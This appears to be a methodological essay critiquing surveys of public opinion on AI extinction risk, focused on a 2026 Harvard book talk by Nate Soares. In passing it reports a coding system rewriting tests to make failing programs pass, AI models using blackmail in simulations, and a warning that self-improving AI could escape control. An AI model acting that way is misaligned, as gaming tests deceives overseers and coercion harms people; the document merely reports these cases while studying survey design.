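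Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, used much longer messages. They randomly assigned Prolific users to read one of five packets of seven or eight pages. Four were neutral explanations of language models or of the recommendation systems that suggest films and products. The fifth, which they called "Doomsday", contained a paper on catastrophic AI risks, a news feature about warnings from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and an account of AI models using blackmail in simulations.

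Hou and colleagues mainly studied whether describing AI in human terms changes opinions, and the evidence mostly suggested that it does not. They tested the Doomsday packet only by comparing its 97 readers' answers before and after reading it. But they also published the averages for 718 readers of the neutral packets, who can serve as a control group. The table shows how the average answers changed on five-point scales.

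| Opinion | Doomsday packet | Neutral packets | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI has a positive impact on society | −0.40 | +0.10 | −0.50 |
| Testing can make AI safe | −0.32 | +0.18 | −0.50 |
| Humans could lose control of AI | −0.14 | −0.55 | +0.41 |

In the last row, people who read a packet of warnings about AI seemed to become slightly less worried about losing control of it. They seemed less worried because Hou and colleagues asked different questions the second time. The first survey used mild statements, such as that people may rely too much on AI, and the second used stronger ones, such as that humans may be unable to turn AI off. Agreement therefore fell in every group, but it fell much less among people who had read the warnings. A before-and-after survey without a comparison group would have missed this effect.

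The size of the effect depends on the placebo. The Doomsday readers' agreement that humans could lose control was 0.21 points higher than expected when compared with people who read about language models, and 0.58 points higher when compared with people who read about recommendation systems. The language model packets included the remark that nobody fully understands these systems, which is close to a statement in the second questionnaire. They were therefore probably not a neutral comparison on that subject. The researchers also excluded people who failed a reading test, which removed 3% of the Doomsday group and about 10% of the others, so the groups may no longer be perfectly matched.

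Experts seem harder to persuade, although the evidence is thin. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and randomly assigned them one of three warnings about technology or a WIRED article that did not mention existential risk. Their opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Field suggests that the experts hold firm worldviews and may be defensive about them. A simpler possibility is that the study was too small, since only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per text.

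Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach*, divided 100 people, including 20 friends and relatives, among four texts about the dangers of AI and asked whether the reading had changed their level of concern. The study found no significant difference between the texts. Because no group read a neutral text, random assignment could not show that any of the four worked.

Wilson nevertheless presents it as definitive that such texts can change people's minds, because 79% of participants said they were more concerned. The answer scale encouraged that result because it had one option for "less concerned", one for "no change" and three for degrees of "more concerned", so a person answering at random would have reported more concern 60% of the time. Participants also had to judge how much their own views had changed, which made it easy to report more concern out of politeness.

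### Ranking messages is not measuring their effect

An October 2025 message test by the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to build public support for action on AI risk, seems to point the other way. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that, of six themes, existential risk did worst and jobs and children did best. They conclude that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public.

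Each of the study's 1,063 American participants saw 15 sets of four messages, drawn from a list of 18, and picked the most and least compelling in each set. This technique, called maximum difference scaling, is good at ranking messages because people can't rate them all highly. But it produces a ranking even if none of the 18 messages would persuade anyone to sign a petition. The study also had no control group, and participants never answered a question about AI risk both before and after a message.

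The result is therefore compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's. Headlines about extinction can make people rate the danger higher, even if the same people find a message about their children's safety more compelling. Each theme also had only three messages, and one unpopular message pulled down the average for mental health, so a different set might have changed the ranking of the themes.

To find out whether extinction messages lead to action, researchers would have to show one to some people and an unrelated message to others, then offer everyone the same petition. Such a test is practical, since Hoes and Gilardi included petition signing as an outcome in their experiments.

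## A Harvard book talk on AI extinction, March 2026

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people went to the Harvard Science Center to hear Nate Soares discuss *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California. The moderator was Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard and is the university's Associate Director of Science Education. They asked the audience the same questions before and after the event and published the answers that month in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

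The speaker and the moderator wrote the study of their own event. They disclose both roles in the paper and give figures detailed enough for a reader to check most of the calculations. But Soares campaigns to end the development of superintelligence, so he had an interest in finding that people who hear his case become more worried.

The survey linked each person's two answers, which the Toronto vote did not do. Unlike the better online experiments, it had no comparison group.

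### An hour on superintelligence

The audience knew what to expect from the talk. Harvard University's *Harvard Science Book Talk* (2026), the online listing, gave the book's full subtitle, *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*, and stated that the race to build such AI had "put us on the path to extinction". The organisers publicised the talk mainly to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences and the Harvard Book Store's mailing list.

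Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. According to *Nate Soares makes the case against artificial superintelligence* (2026), a report in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, he opened with a story about scientists who breed highly intelligent crabs and plan to let them control factories and weapons. He argued that developers likewise train AI systems instead of designing their inner workings, so nobody knows what goes on inside them. Training also rewards measurable stand-ins for what people want, such as a user's approval. His example was a coding system that sometimes rewrites the tests when told to fix a program that fails them. He warned that a far more capable system with misdirected goals could keep improving itself until people could no longer control it. He wanted to stop the development of superintelligence, but not of chatbots, self-driving cars or AI for medical research.

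Kestin then questioned Soares for about 35 minutes, using counterarguments he had gathered from colleagues and people who work on AI safety. For instance, he asked whether language models might be easier to align with human goals than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for the last 13 minutes.

Kestin and Soares describe the conversation as two-sided. It tested the case more than a lecture would have, but Soares could reply to every objection, and nobody on stage was there to argue against him. The Tech reports that when he was asked about research that tries to explain how AI systems reach their decisions, he replied that it was progressing too slowly to keep up. The Toronto audience would have heard an opponent respond to that. The Harvard survey measures how people answered after hearing an advocate face friendly but real questioning,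 which falls short of measuring their considered opinion.

### The seven answers and the word "unimpeded"

Attendees scanned a code with their phones and answered anonymously. For the main question, they chose one of seven ranges for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity (the "extinction probability" below). Kestin and Soares replaced each range with its midpoint to calculate averages.

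| Range | Description on the form | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | Very unlikely or impossible | 2.5% |
| 5–20% | Unlikely | 12.5% |
| 20–40% | Possible but unlikely | 30% |
| 40–60% | Roughly a coin flip | 50% |
| 60–80% | More likely than not | 70% |
| 80–95% | Very likely | 87.5% |
| Above 95% | Near certain | 97.5% |

Ranges are quick to use on a phone, but they hide some changes and exaggerate others. A person who moves from 41% to 59% appears not to have moved, while one who moves from 39% to 41% appears to have risen by 20 points. The paper acknowledges that the ranges limit the detail in its data.

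Respondents also had to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", so their answers were conditional on that assumption. Suppose someone thinks the risk is 40% if companies carry on freely and 10% if governments step in, and considers the two scenarios equally likely. Their overall estimate is 25%, but the correct answer to the Harvard question is 40%.

A built-in assumption can change an estimate a great deal. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked AI experts in May and June for the chance that, by 2100, an AI-related catastrophe kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2% assuming slow AI progress and 10% assuming rapid progress. The assumption at Harvard concerned intervention rather than speed, so its effect could be quite different in size.

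Both surveys contained the same assumption, so it does not by itself explain why answers rose, but it does affect what the rise means. Soares told the audience that the situation was not hopeless, and that people who take the book to mean humanity is doomed have missed the "If" in its title. An attendee could have left both more worried about unrestricted development and more hopeful that governments would prevent it, and the survey would have recorded only the worry.

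People were also asked how confident they were in their estimate, what their job or affiliation was, and whether they agreed with the global-priority statement. In that statement, published in 2023, the Center for AI Safety said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. After the event, people were also asked how much they had heard about the arguments beforehand.

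### What changed in an hour

The main results cover the 89 people who completed both surveys.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean extinction probability | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Median range | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Gave a probability of 40% or more | 57% | 65% |
| Mean confidence, from 1 to 5 | 2.72 | 3.02 |
| "Very" or "completely" confident | 17% | 28% |
| Agreed with the global-priority statement | 93% | 96% |
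| Strongly agreed with it | 73% | 85% |

On the extinction question, 29 people chose a higher range the second time, six chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one.

Kestin and Soares conclude that the median rose from 50% to 70%, about three times the 6.4-point rise in the mean. The median is the 45th of the 89 answers, ranked from lowest to highest. Because the answers were ranges, it can only move from one midpoint to another, and a single person switching from 40–60% to 60–80% may be enough to move it. The mean is a better guide to how much the audience as a whole changed.

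Most people did not move, and those who did moved a long way, so the mean rise of 6.4 points can also mislead. If the published means are right, the 29 people who moved up rose by more than 21 points on average. The midpoints of neighbouring ranges are never more than 20 points apart, so at least one person must have moved up by more than one range.

Agreement with the global-priority statement rose from 93% to 96%, a net gain of only two people, from 83 to 85. The number who strongly agreed rose from 65 to 76. There was little room for a larger change because nearly three-quarters of the audience had already chosen the highest answer before Soares spoke.

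Confidence rose for 31 people and fell for seven. People whose extinction estimates rose also tended to become more confident, with a correlation of 0.29. The paper interprets this as a sign that they had updated their beliefs and felt they understood the issue better. This is possible, but the correlation is weak, and people can feel surer without being better informed. The Manchester poll tested what participants had learned, but the Harvard survey included no factual questions, so it can't distinguish people who understood the argument from people who were impressed by a confident speaker.

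### Where 3,734 to 1 comes from

The paper reports a likelihood ratio of 3,734:1 for the rise in extinction estimates. A likelihood ratio compares how well two hypotheses predict the same data, in this case whether each of the 35 people who changed their answers raised or lowered their estimate.

Suppose each of them had a probability p of moving up. The probability of a particular sequence of 29 rises and six falls is then:

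p²⁹ × (1 − p)⁶

One hypothesis is that rises and falls were equally likely, so p = 1/2. The other sets p to whatever value fits the data best, which is the share that actually rose, 29/35, or about 83%. Dividing one result by the other gives:

(29/35)²⁹ × (6/35)⁶ ÷ (1/2)³⁵ ≈ 3,734

Of the 15 people who said they had heard only a little about the subject, nine moved up and none moved down. The best-fitting value of p is therefore 1, which gives nine rises out of nine a probability of 1. If rises and falls were equally likely, that probability would be (1/2)⁹, or 1 in 512, so the ratio of the two probabilities is 512:1.

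The same formula reproduces the paper's ratio of 3,591:1 for confidence, from 31 rises and seven falls. Its ratio of 223:1 for the global-priority statement corresponds to 17 rises and three falls. Of the 89 people, 65 already strongly agreed with that statement, so only 24 could have moved up, and about 70% of them did.

These ratios overstate the support for the winning hypothesis, because the researchers chose its value of p after seeing the answers. A hypothesis fitted this way can never do worse than equal chances. If only one person had changed their answer, the ratio would have been 2:1 in favour of a general tendency to move in that direction, although one person's change is not evidence of a tendency.

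A fairer rival would have to commit itself in advance. One way is to treat every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally plausible (a uniform prior) and average the predictions over all of them. This gives:

2³⁵ ÷ (36 × 1,623,160) ≈ 588

There are 1,623,160 ways to choose which six of the 35 people moved down. The ratio falls from 3,734:1 to about 588:1, which is still strong evidence against equal chances. A conventional test also gives evidence against equal chances, since 29 or more rises out of 35 would occur about once in 17,000 tries if rises and falls were equally likely.

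Kestin and Soares also used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which takes the size of each change into account. It ranks the 35 changes from smallest to largest and adds up the ranks of the falls. If each change had been equally likely to be a rise or a fall, the falls would be expected to account for about half of the total of 630. They accounted for 73, partly because there were only six of them and partly because they tended to be smaller than the rises.

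So chance is a very poor explanation of why more people moved up than down, but the calculation doesn't show what made them move. The ratio would be 3,734:1 whenever 29 people moved up and six moved down, whether or not the talk was the cause. The testing and demand effects described in the previous section could both increase the share of people who moved up. The paper lists social pressure as a limitation that anonymity reduces but does not eliminate. It does not list the lack of a control group.

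The two surveys were only about an hour apart, so news is unlikely to have raised people's answers, and it is reasonable to believe that something about the event did. The surveys do not show whether the arguments were the cause, or whether people still gave the higher answers a week later.

The ratio also leaves out the 54 people who gave the same answer twice. It would be the same if 5,400 people had kept their answer, so it does not measure how persuasive the event was.

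### The 91 people missing from the comparison

Of the roughly 180 attendees, 129 completed the survey before the talk and 113 completed the one after it. Researchers matched 89 people across the two surveys. Another 40 answered only the first and 24 only the second, which leaves about 27 who answered neither. The surveys therefore can't show whether the views of about 91 people, just over half of the audience, changed.

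The figures that 33% moved up and 7% moved down therefore apply to 89 people. To see what they imply for the whole audience, one can ask what would happen if the missing people had all behaved in the same way:

| | Lowest possible share | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|
| Moved up | 29/180 = 16% | 120/180 = 67% |
| Moved down | 6/180 = 3% | 97/180 = 54% |

The upper limit for each row assumes that all 91 missing people moved in that direction. Without an assumption about them, the data don't show whether more of the audience moved up than down.

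These limits assume that all 91 people moved the same way, which is not believable. Among the matched participants, rises outnumbered falls by 23. To cancel that out, falls would have to outnumber rises by 23 among the missing people, nearly the opposite of the pattern among those who answered twice. That is hard to believe if most of the missing people arrived late, left early or didn't bother with a second form.

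A smaller distortion is much more plausible, because people who found the talk unconvincing may have been less willing to fill in another questionnaire. If none of the people who skipped it changed their minds, the average rise across the audience would be about 3.2 points, half the published figure.

The paper notes possible non-response bias and excludes unmatched answers from its main analysis. It does not report how the 40 people who answered only before the talk compared with those who also answered afterward. Similar average answers before the talk would have been reassuring, but they would not have shown how the people who dropped out reacted to it.

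### A high starting point

Regression to the mean, which complicated some of the results from Dallas and Meta's forum, matters here because the audience started so high. If researchers pick people for their high answers, the group's average will tend to fall the second time. In the simplest case:

expected second answer = m + r(x − m)

Here m is the average of the population the group was picked from, x is the group's first average, and r is the correlation between people's answers on two occasions. With an invented population average of 20%, a first average of 50.5% and a correlation of 0.8, the expected second average is 44.4%. To reach 56.9%, the event would then have had to raise the average by 12.5 points rather than 6.4.

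That calculation overstates the problem, because nobody selected the audience by its survey answers. People decided to come before they answered the survey, and an interest in extinction probably lasts longer than one evening. Some may still have come because they were unusually worried that week. Regression to the mean would tend to lower the average of such an audience, so it cannot explain why the average rose, and if it had any effect, it made the published rise too small.

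Regression to the mean could still affect individuals within the audience. If much of the movement had been random, low starting estimates would have risen and high ones would have fallen. Kestin and Soares found that starting estimates did not significantly predict who shifted, which suggests that regression to the mean was not a major influence.

### Newcomers, enthusiasts and ten experts

The paper's main finding about persuasion is that people who knew less beforehand changed their views more. The table shows the published percentages as numbers of people. The last column gives each likelihood ratio recalculated with every value of p treated as equally plausible.

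| Heard about the arguments before | People | Up | Same | Down | Mean change (points) | Published ratio | Averaged ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 | 512:1 | 51:1 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 | 18:1 | 4.5:1 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 | 13:1 | 3.6:1 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 | 4:1 | 1.3:1 |

The one remaining person had heard nothing at all, and must have moved up to bring the total number of rises to 29.

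The pattern makes sense, since someone who has read about AI risk for years is unlikely to hear much in 13 minutes that they haven't already considered. It also fits the New Haven poll, where discussion clearly affected views on the obscure issue of revenue sharing but had an uncertain effect on views about the much-publicised airport. Chance is a poor explanation for the difference between people who had heard a little and those who had heard a great deal. If the two groups had been equally likely to move up, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur only about 1% of the time.

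A bigger difficulty is that the survey measured familiarity only after the event, when attendees already knew how they had reacted to it. Those surprised by the talk might decide in hindsight that they had known only "a little", while those who had learned nothing new might say "a great deal".

This could create a gradient where none exists. For example, 30 people might all know the same amount before a talk that persuades 15 of them. If ten of the persuaded people and five of the others later say they had known "a little," two-thirds of that group will have been persuaded, compared with one-third of everyone else. The apparent newcomers will seem twice as easy to persuade. Kestin and Soares caution that people's ratings of their own familiarity may not match their knowledge, but they don't discuss this effect of asking after the talk.

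They report that familiarity was not significantly related to people's estimates before the event but was negatively related to their estimates afterwards, and they conclude that the event created the difference. Asking about familiarity after the event weakens that conclusion, because the same pattern would appear if people's reactions to the event had influenced how they rated their earlier knowledge.

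The starting estimates also show that these newcomers were unusual. If familiarity with the arguments made little difference beforehand, people who had heard only a little about them already put the risk at about 50%. The 12-point rise is therefore a poor predictor of how newcomers who did not attend would react.

The result for experts ran the other way, with none of the ten moving up and two (20%) moving down. If each expert had had the same 22% chance of moving up as the people who had heard a great deal, there would still have been about an 8% chance that none of them did. The averaged ratio of 1.3:1 is almost no evidence. For this group alone, the paper tested for a fall instead of a rise. Even so, the result was far from significant (p = 0.25), and the paper calls the reversal tentative.

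It nevertheless suggests that experts may have been better able to appreciate Kestin's counterarguments, such as the one about language models learning from human writing. That is a reasonable hypothesis for a larger study to test. But a change of roughly one range by each of two people does not really need an explanation, particularly when one of them might have pressed the wrong button.

It is also unclear what the ten were experts in. "Expert level" was the highest answer to a question about how much people had heard or read about the arguments for AI risk, and nobody checked the answers. The category could therefore include a devoted reader of Yudkowsky and should exclude a machine-learning engineer who had never followed the debate. Field found that many AI experts were highly skilled in machine learning but had limited exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. The expert row is therefore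 weak evidence of how AI researchers would react to the talk.

### Comparison with AI researchers

Kestin and Soares adapted their extinction question from a survey of people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The 1,321 researchers who answered the version they adapted, in October 2023, gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). Before the event, the Harvard audience's mean was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean, and its median was ten times theirs.

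Much of the gap between the two surveys is probably due to how people came to take them. Grace and colleagues contacted researchers regardless of their views, offered a $50 reward, and kept the survey's description vague to avoid attracting people with strong opinions about the risks. Only 15% of those contacted took part, so some self-selection may remain, but their checks found no sign of a large bias. Harvard's listing, by contrast, advertised a talk on human extinction to anyone who might be interested.

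The questions also differed more than they appear to. The researchers could type any number and were not told to assume that companies would be left alone. At Harvard, people chose from seven options, of which only one was below 5% and five were above 20%. Such a list may suggest that a sensible answer lies somewhere in the middle.

Small changes in wording also affected the researchers' answers. Another group of 661 gave a median probability of 10% that humans' *inability to control* advanced AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment. That was twice the median for the broader question, even though losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause such an outcome and so should be no more probable. Grace and colleagues stress that their respondents are experts in AI, not forecasting, and regard framing effects as a reason to doubt the accuracy of the estimates.

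The Harvard audience's answers therefore can't be judged wrong just because they differ from the researchers' 5%. Kestin and Soares suggest that researchers' estimates could be too low, because people who choose a career in AI may be inclined to think its problems are solvable. Researchers who had thought a lot about the question gave a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little. Thinking about the question may have raised their estimates, or they may have thought about it more because they already saw a danger.

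The survey's age also weakens the comparison, because AI improved greatly between October 2023 and March 2026 and researchers may have changed their minds. AI Impacts' *FAQ* mentions a 2024 round of the same survey but describes its results as forthcoming.

### Comparison with voters and undergraduates

Several surveys have used the same wording for the global-priority statement, so responses to it can be compared more closely. In the paper's comparison, 93% of the audience agreed with the statement before the event, versus 70% of American voters and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates.

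The 70% comes from the AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*. YouGov surveyed 1,001 voters online for the institute from 18 to 21 July 2023. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, and in the announcement it describes its core mission as demonstrating that the public has valid concerns about AI. The figure may still be right, but other surveys have found much less agreement. In multi-country research for the UK government, agreement with almost identical wording ranged from 40% in Germany to 56% in South Korea.

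The undergraduate figure comes from Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI*. They emailed all Harvard undergraduates in April 2024 and received 326 responses. They kept the 273 from students who passed an attention check, which told them to choose a particular answer. Students could answer "neutral", so 40% agreement does not mean that 60% disagreed.

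These students were also self-selected, so they may not be representative of Harvard undergraduates. Computer science students were over-represented, and Hirabayashi and colleagues point out that people interested in technology are more likely to open a survey about AI. Students who had taken a class on AI were also more likely to agree with the statement, so the figure for all undergraduates may have been a little below 40%.

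Only four of the 89 matched participants at the talk were undergraduates. Half worked outside academia, and 13 were retired. The 40% figure comes from a college and the 93% figure from a mostly non-student audience two years later, so the gap between them can't show how much more worried Harvard students become once they take an interest in the subject.

Agreement with the statement is also a weak sign of what worries people most. When Hirabayashi and colleagues asked students to describe their biggest concerns about generative AI in their own words, 44 wrote about job losses and 9 about extinction.

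Kestin and Soares acknowledge the differences in population and date, but add that the high agreement at their event is consistent with the public having become more concerned as AI has advanced. YouGov did find an increase in concern since 2023, but almost entirely among liberals, who may well have been over-represented in an audience in Cambridge, Massachusetts. An event that attracted worried people would produce high agreement even if public opinion had not changed, so the result is not evidence of a trend.

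A more recent poll better shows how far the audience differed from the public in 2026. In the survey of registered voters that Jain reported, 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. After the talk, just over half of the matched participants put the probability at 60% or more. The poll took place less than three months after the talk, so the passage of time is unlikely to explain the gap, although the instruction to assume unimpeded development may explain some of it.

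## Which conclusions survive without random sampling or a control group

The Harvard audience chose to attend, and nobody surveyed a comparable group that missed the talk. Other studies of opinion on AI risk share one or both of these weaknesses. The table compares eight of the cases, and its last column covers only the main published results.

| Case | How people came to take part | Balance | Control group | Linked answers | Later follow-up |
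|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manchester, 1994 | Random sample, 35% of those interviewed came | Two-sided booklet, rival panels | No | Yes | No |
| New Haven, 2002 | Random sample, 13% came | Two-sided booklet, rival panels | Yes, by lottery over the order of topics | Yes | No |
| America in One Room, 2019 | Probability panel | Briefing materials, competing experts | Yes, but it differed at the start | Yes | Yes, for over a year |
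| Meta's forum, 2023 | Opt-in panels, 39% of those invited took part | Vetted briefing, topics set with the sponsor | Yes, by lottery before people decided whether to attend | Yes | No |
| Munk Debate, 2023 | Ticket buyers | Two speakers on each side | No | No | No |
| Existential Risk Observatory, 2022–23 | Paid online volunteers | One-sided | No | Yes | No |
| AI Impacts | Online participants | One-sided in the main round | Placebo argument | Yes | No |
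| Harvard, 2026 | People who chose to attend a talk | Advocate questioned by a moderator | No | Yes, for 89 of about 180 | No |

None of the five studies about AI drew a random sample of the public. Random samples are expensive, particularly when the organisers also pay for travel. Dennis, Fishkin and colleagues report in *How Polarized is America . . . Really?* that America in One Room brought voters from 47 states to Dallas. Linking each person's answers from before and after the event is much cheaper, and only the Munk Debate did not do this.

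### Nine conclusions, from weakest to strongest

Every conclusion from a survey depends on both data and assumptions. The stronger the assumptions, the less credible the conclusion, a trade-off that the economist Manski (2026) calls the law of decreasing credibility in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*. The next table applies this law to a survey like Harvard's.

| | Conclusion | Assumption it needs | Does the event survey support it? |
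|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The respondents held these views | They understood the question and answered honestly | Mostly |
| 2 | Their answers changed | The two sets of answers come from the same people | Yes, if the answers are linked |
| 3 | The event caused the change | Their average would otherwise have stayed about the same | Often, over a short interval |
| 4 | Newcomers moved more because they were newcomers | Newcomers are correctly identified and differ in no other relevant way | Only weakly |
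| 5 | The change lasts | People do not drift back | No |
| 6 | Other audiences would move likewise | They would react as this audience did | Only as a guess about similar audiences |
| 7 | The public holds these views | Respondents resemble the public | No |
| 8 | The informed public would hold them | Respondents resemble the public, would react like it, and heard a balanced case | No |
| 9 | The views are correct | People who hear the case judge the danger accurately | No |

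The conclusions are ordered roughly by how much each requires, but some later ones don't depend on earlier ones. For example, an ordinary poll of a random sample can support the seventh without measuring the effect of an event.

Even the first conclusion needs some care, because answers depend partly on the question's wording and the options offered. The Harvard figures are best read as what 89 people chose from seven options, on the assumption that companies proceed largely unimpeded. With that qualification, the first two conclusions are secure: these people were very worried before the talk, and 35 of them gave a different answer afterwards.

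### Whether the event caused the change

Campbell and Stanley, in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, call this kind of study the one-group pretest-posttest design. They write it as O₁ X O₂, where each O is an observation and X is the event between them. They use it as a "bad example" to show what can go wrong, but consider it worth using when nothing better is possible.

The first problem Campbell and Stanley list is history, meaning other events between the two observations. In 1940 a researcher gave students Nazi propaganda to read, and France fell while they were reading it. The students' attitudes changed, but Campbell and Stanley think the news was a more likely cause than the propaganda. People can also change without any outside event. *Quasi-Experimental Research*, a textbook chapter, cites a review of depression treatments in which patients on waiting lists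 improved by 10 to 15% on average before treatment.

How serious these problems are depends on the case. Only about an hour passed between the two Harvard surveys, and Campbell and Stanley say history may be a trivial problem over one or two hours, apart from distractions such as laughter in the room. They also warn that people grow tired, hungry or bored during a study, but none of these would obviously make someone expect human extinction. The form offered the same seven ranges both times, so the instrument did not change. Regression to the mean would have lowered this audience's high average, not raised it.

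The causal reading has a good defence, because the shift was lopsided, the interval was short, and no other event is known that could explain it. We can conclude that a fire alarm emptied a building without a control group. Physicists also often rely on before-and-after comparisons, and Campbell and Stanley accept this where a laboratory can isolate an experiment from outside influences.

The same defence would be much weaker for the rise in positive views of AI at Meta's forum, because chatbot use also rose between the two surveys.

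Even at Harvard, the defence cannot separate the effect of the arguments from demand effects. Campbell and Stanley expect demand effects to be more likely when the event is obviously connected to the final questions, as it was here.

### How wrong the assumption would have to be

A reader who distrusts the defence can calculate how far the audience's average would have had to move without the talk to overturn it. The second average for these 89 people was 56.9%. If they had never heard the talk, it could in principle have been anything from 0% to 100%, so on the data alone the effect was between −43.1 and +56.9 points.

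Manski recommends starting with such an agnostic range and then finding out how much each added assumption narrows it. Suppose that without the talk the average would have moved by no more than *d* points, in either direction, from its starting value of 50.5%. Then:

6.4 − d ≤ effect ≤ 6.4 + d

If *d* is 3, the effect was between 3.4 and 9.4 points. The talk's effect could be zero only if *d* were at least 6.4. Allowing for chance lowers that threshold. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 15 points, the margin of error on the average change would be about ±3.1 points, so a background rise of a little over 3 points would be enough to put the result in doubt.

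Some statisticians have found worst-case ranges too wide to be useful. One was William Cochran, who had proposed a similar calculation for surveys with missing answers in 1954, with Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey. Manski replies that researchers who report a wide range are being honest about what the data show, while most of the precision in a precise figure may come from an assumption that few people find credible.

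For the Harvard survey, the agnostic range is too wide to be useful. The narrower range is useful because it shows that a believer and a sceptic disagree about whether answering the same question twice, an hour apart, could by itself raise an audience's average by several points.

### A comparison with AI Impacts

AI Impacts' online survey gives a rough idea of how far answers move when people estimate the risk twice. One measure is net upward movement, the percentage of people who raised their estimate minus the percentage who lowered it.

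| | Moved up | Moved down | Net upward movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard audience (89 people) | 33% | 7% | 26 points |
| AI Impacts, main round (500 people) | 20% | 15% | 5 points |

Views shifted by 26 points at Harvard and 5 points in AI Impacts' online survey. The margin of error on that 21-point difference is about ±13, so chance is a poor explanation for it. Even if AI Impacts' whole shift came from asking people twice and hinting at what the researchers were interested in, and this had the same effect at Harvard, the talk would still account for 21 of the 26 points. To explain the whole Harvard shift, these influences would have to be about five times as strong there as online.

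The comparison is suggestive because AI Impacts' participants also estimated the risk before and after meeting an argument, yet their answers shifted far less.

However, AI Impacts' participants cannot serve as a control group for the talk. Most of them read a real argument, so their 5-point change may include some persuasion. They also started with much lower estimates than the Harvard audience, and AI Impacts found that changes in their estimates depended on the type of answer form. Perhaps most importantly, they answered alone, while the Harvard audience answered in a hall with a speaker who had just spent an hour making a case. If the social pressure to give a higher answer was much stronger in the hall, an online survey would not reveal it.

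The benchmark is also unstable. In the small AI Impacts round that included counterarguments, the net movement was −35 points. Subtracting that from Harvard's 26-point movement would attribute 61 points to the talk, more than twice the movement that occurred.

A difference-in-differences estimate could still be calculated from these numbers, but it would assume parallel trends in two groups that had not answered the same questions over the same period. Manski calls the parallel trends assumption questionable even in ordinary policy research, where both groups have usually done so.

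### Newcomers, later weeks and other audiences

Showing that newcomers changed their views more *because* they were new to the topic requires more evidence than showing that the event had an effect. Even if the Harvard organisers had measured familiarity before the talk, people who had heard little about AI risk might also have trusted a visiting expert more or been less used to estimating probabilities, and either trait could explain the larger change.

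An organiser can't randomly assign people to be experts or newcomers, but could partly randomise how familiar they are with the arguments. A week before the talk, the organiser would send a summary of the arguments to a randomly chosen half of the people who had registered. Everyone would then give an estimate just before and just after the talk. If already knowing the arguments makes a talk less persuasive, the estimates of people who had read the summary should change less.

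Campbell and Stanley describe how researchers use a control group to establish the average effect, but then ignore it when they look for the people who changed most, and so mistake regression to the mean for an effect. Researchers therefore need to compare newcomers who heard the talk with newcomers who did not.

A survey conducted only at the event cannot show whether changes in opinion last. In the Dallas poll, most of the change in policy opinions had disappeared within ten months, even though participants had spent a long weekend in discussion. A change measured after a talk of about an hour may well not be permanent either.

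The survey also doesn't show how a different audience would react. Campbell and Stanley give the example of a researcher who asks ten school systems to take part in an experiment, and nine refuse. The tenth probably has higher morale and more enthusiasm for improvement, so a teaching method that works there might fail elsewhere. Similarly, the people who come to a talk on extinction may be the ones most willing to be persuaded.

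The Harvard survey includes one small test of whether the type of audience matters. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports no significant difference between the 25 participants from academia and the 64 from outside it in how far their views shifted. With a standard deviation of 15 points, the margin of error on that difference would be about ±7 points, so the survey could easily have missed a difference as large as the whole average shift.

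Campbell and Stanley acknowledge that all generalisation involves some guesswork. They argue that scientists assume a certain "stickiness" in nature, meaning that the more alike two situations are, the more likely they are to follow the same laws. So it is reasonable to expect a similar result if Soares gave the same talk to another self-selected audience in a university town. The guess is much weaker for a school assembly or a trade union conference. Manski calls generalising too far "wishful extrapolation". The Harvard paper comes close to this when it concludes that a structured public event can shift risk perceptions, particularly among newcomers, although it notes among its limitations that the result for other formats, speakers and audiences is unknown.

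Campbell and Manski also disagree about whether internal validity should come first. Campbell thought it should, since there is little point in generalising an effect that may not exist. Manski objects that researchers then tend to study whatever they can measure credibly, even if it isn't what anyone needs to know.

What an event survey needs to measure depends on its purpose. A group deciding whether to repeat a talk for a similar crowd needs to know how the talk affects people who choose to attend, and a survey with a control group would measure that well. A government that wants to know how a national information campaign would affect the public needs an estimate for the whole public, and even an excellent measurement of the Harvard audience would be a poor substitute.

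### From an audience to the public

A control group would not help to show whether an audience's views represent the public's, because that depends on how the audience was sampled. The American Association for Public Opinion Research's *Report of the AAPOR Task Force on Non-Probability Sampling* (Baker, Brick and colleagues, 2013) describes three ways in which samples drawn without random selection can go wrong. All three could apply to the Harvard survey. Most of the public had no chance of hearing about the event (exclusion bias). Those who did hear about it decided for themselves whether to come (selection bias). Many of those who came did not complete both surveys (non-participation bias).

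A larger audience would not solve the problem. In 1936 the Literary Digest magazine received 2.3 million replies to its poll on the American presidential election and still predicted the wrong winner, while George Gallup got the result right with a quota sample. A flawed method can also look reliable for years, as the magazine's did when it correctly predicted every presidential election from 1920 to 1932.

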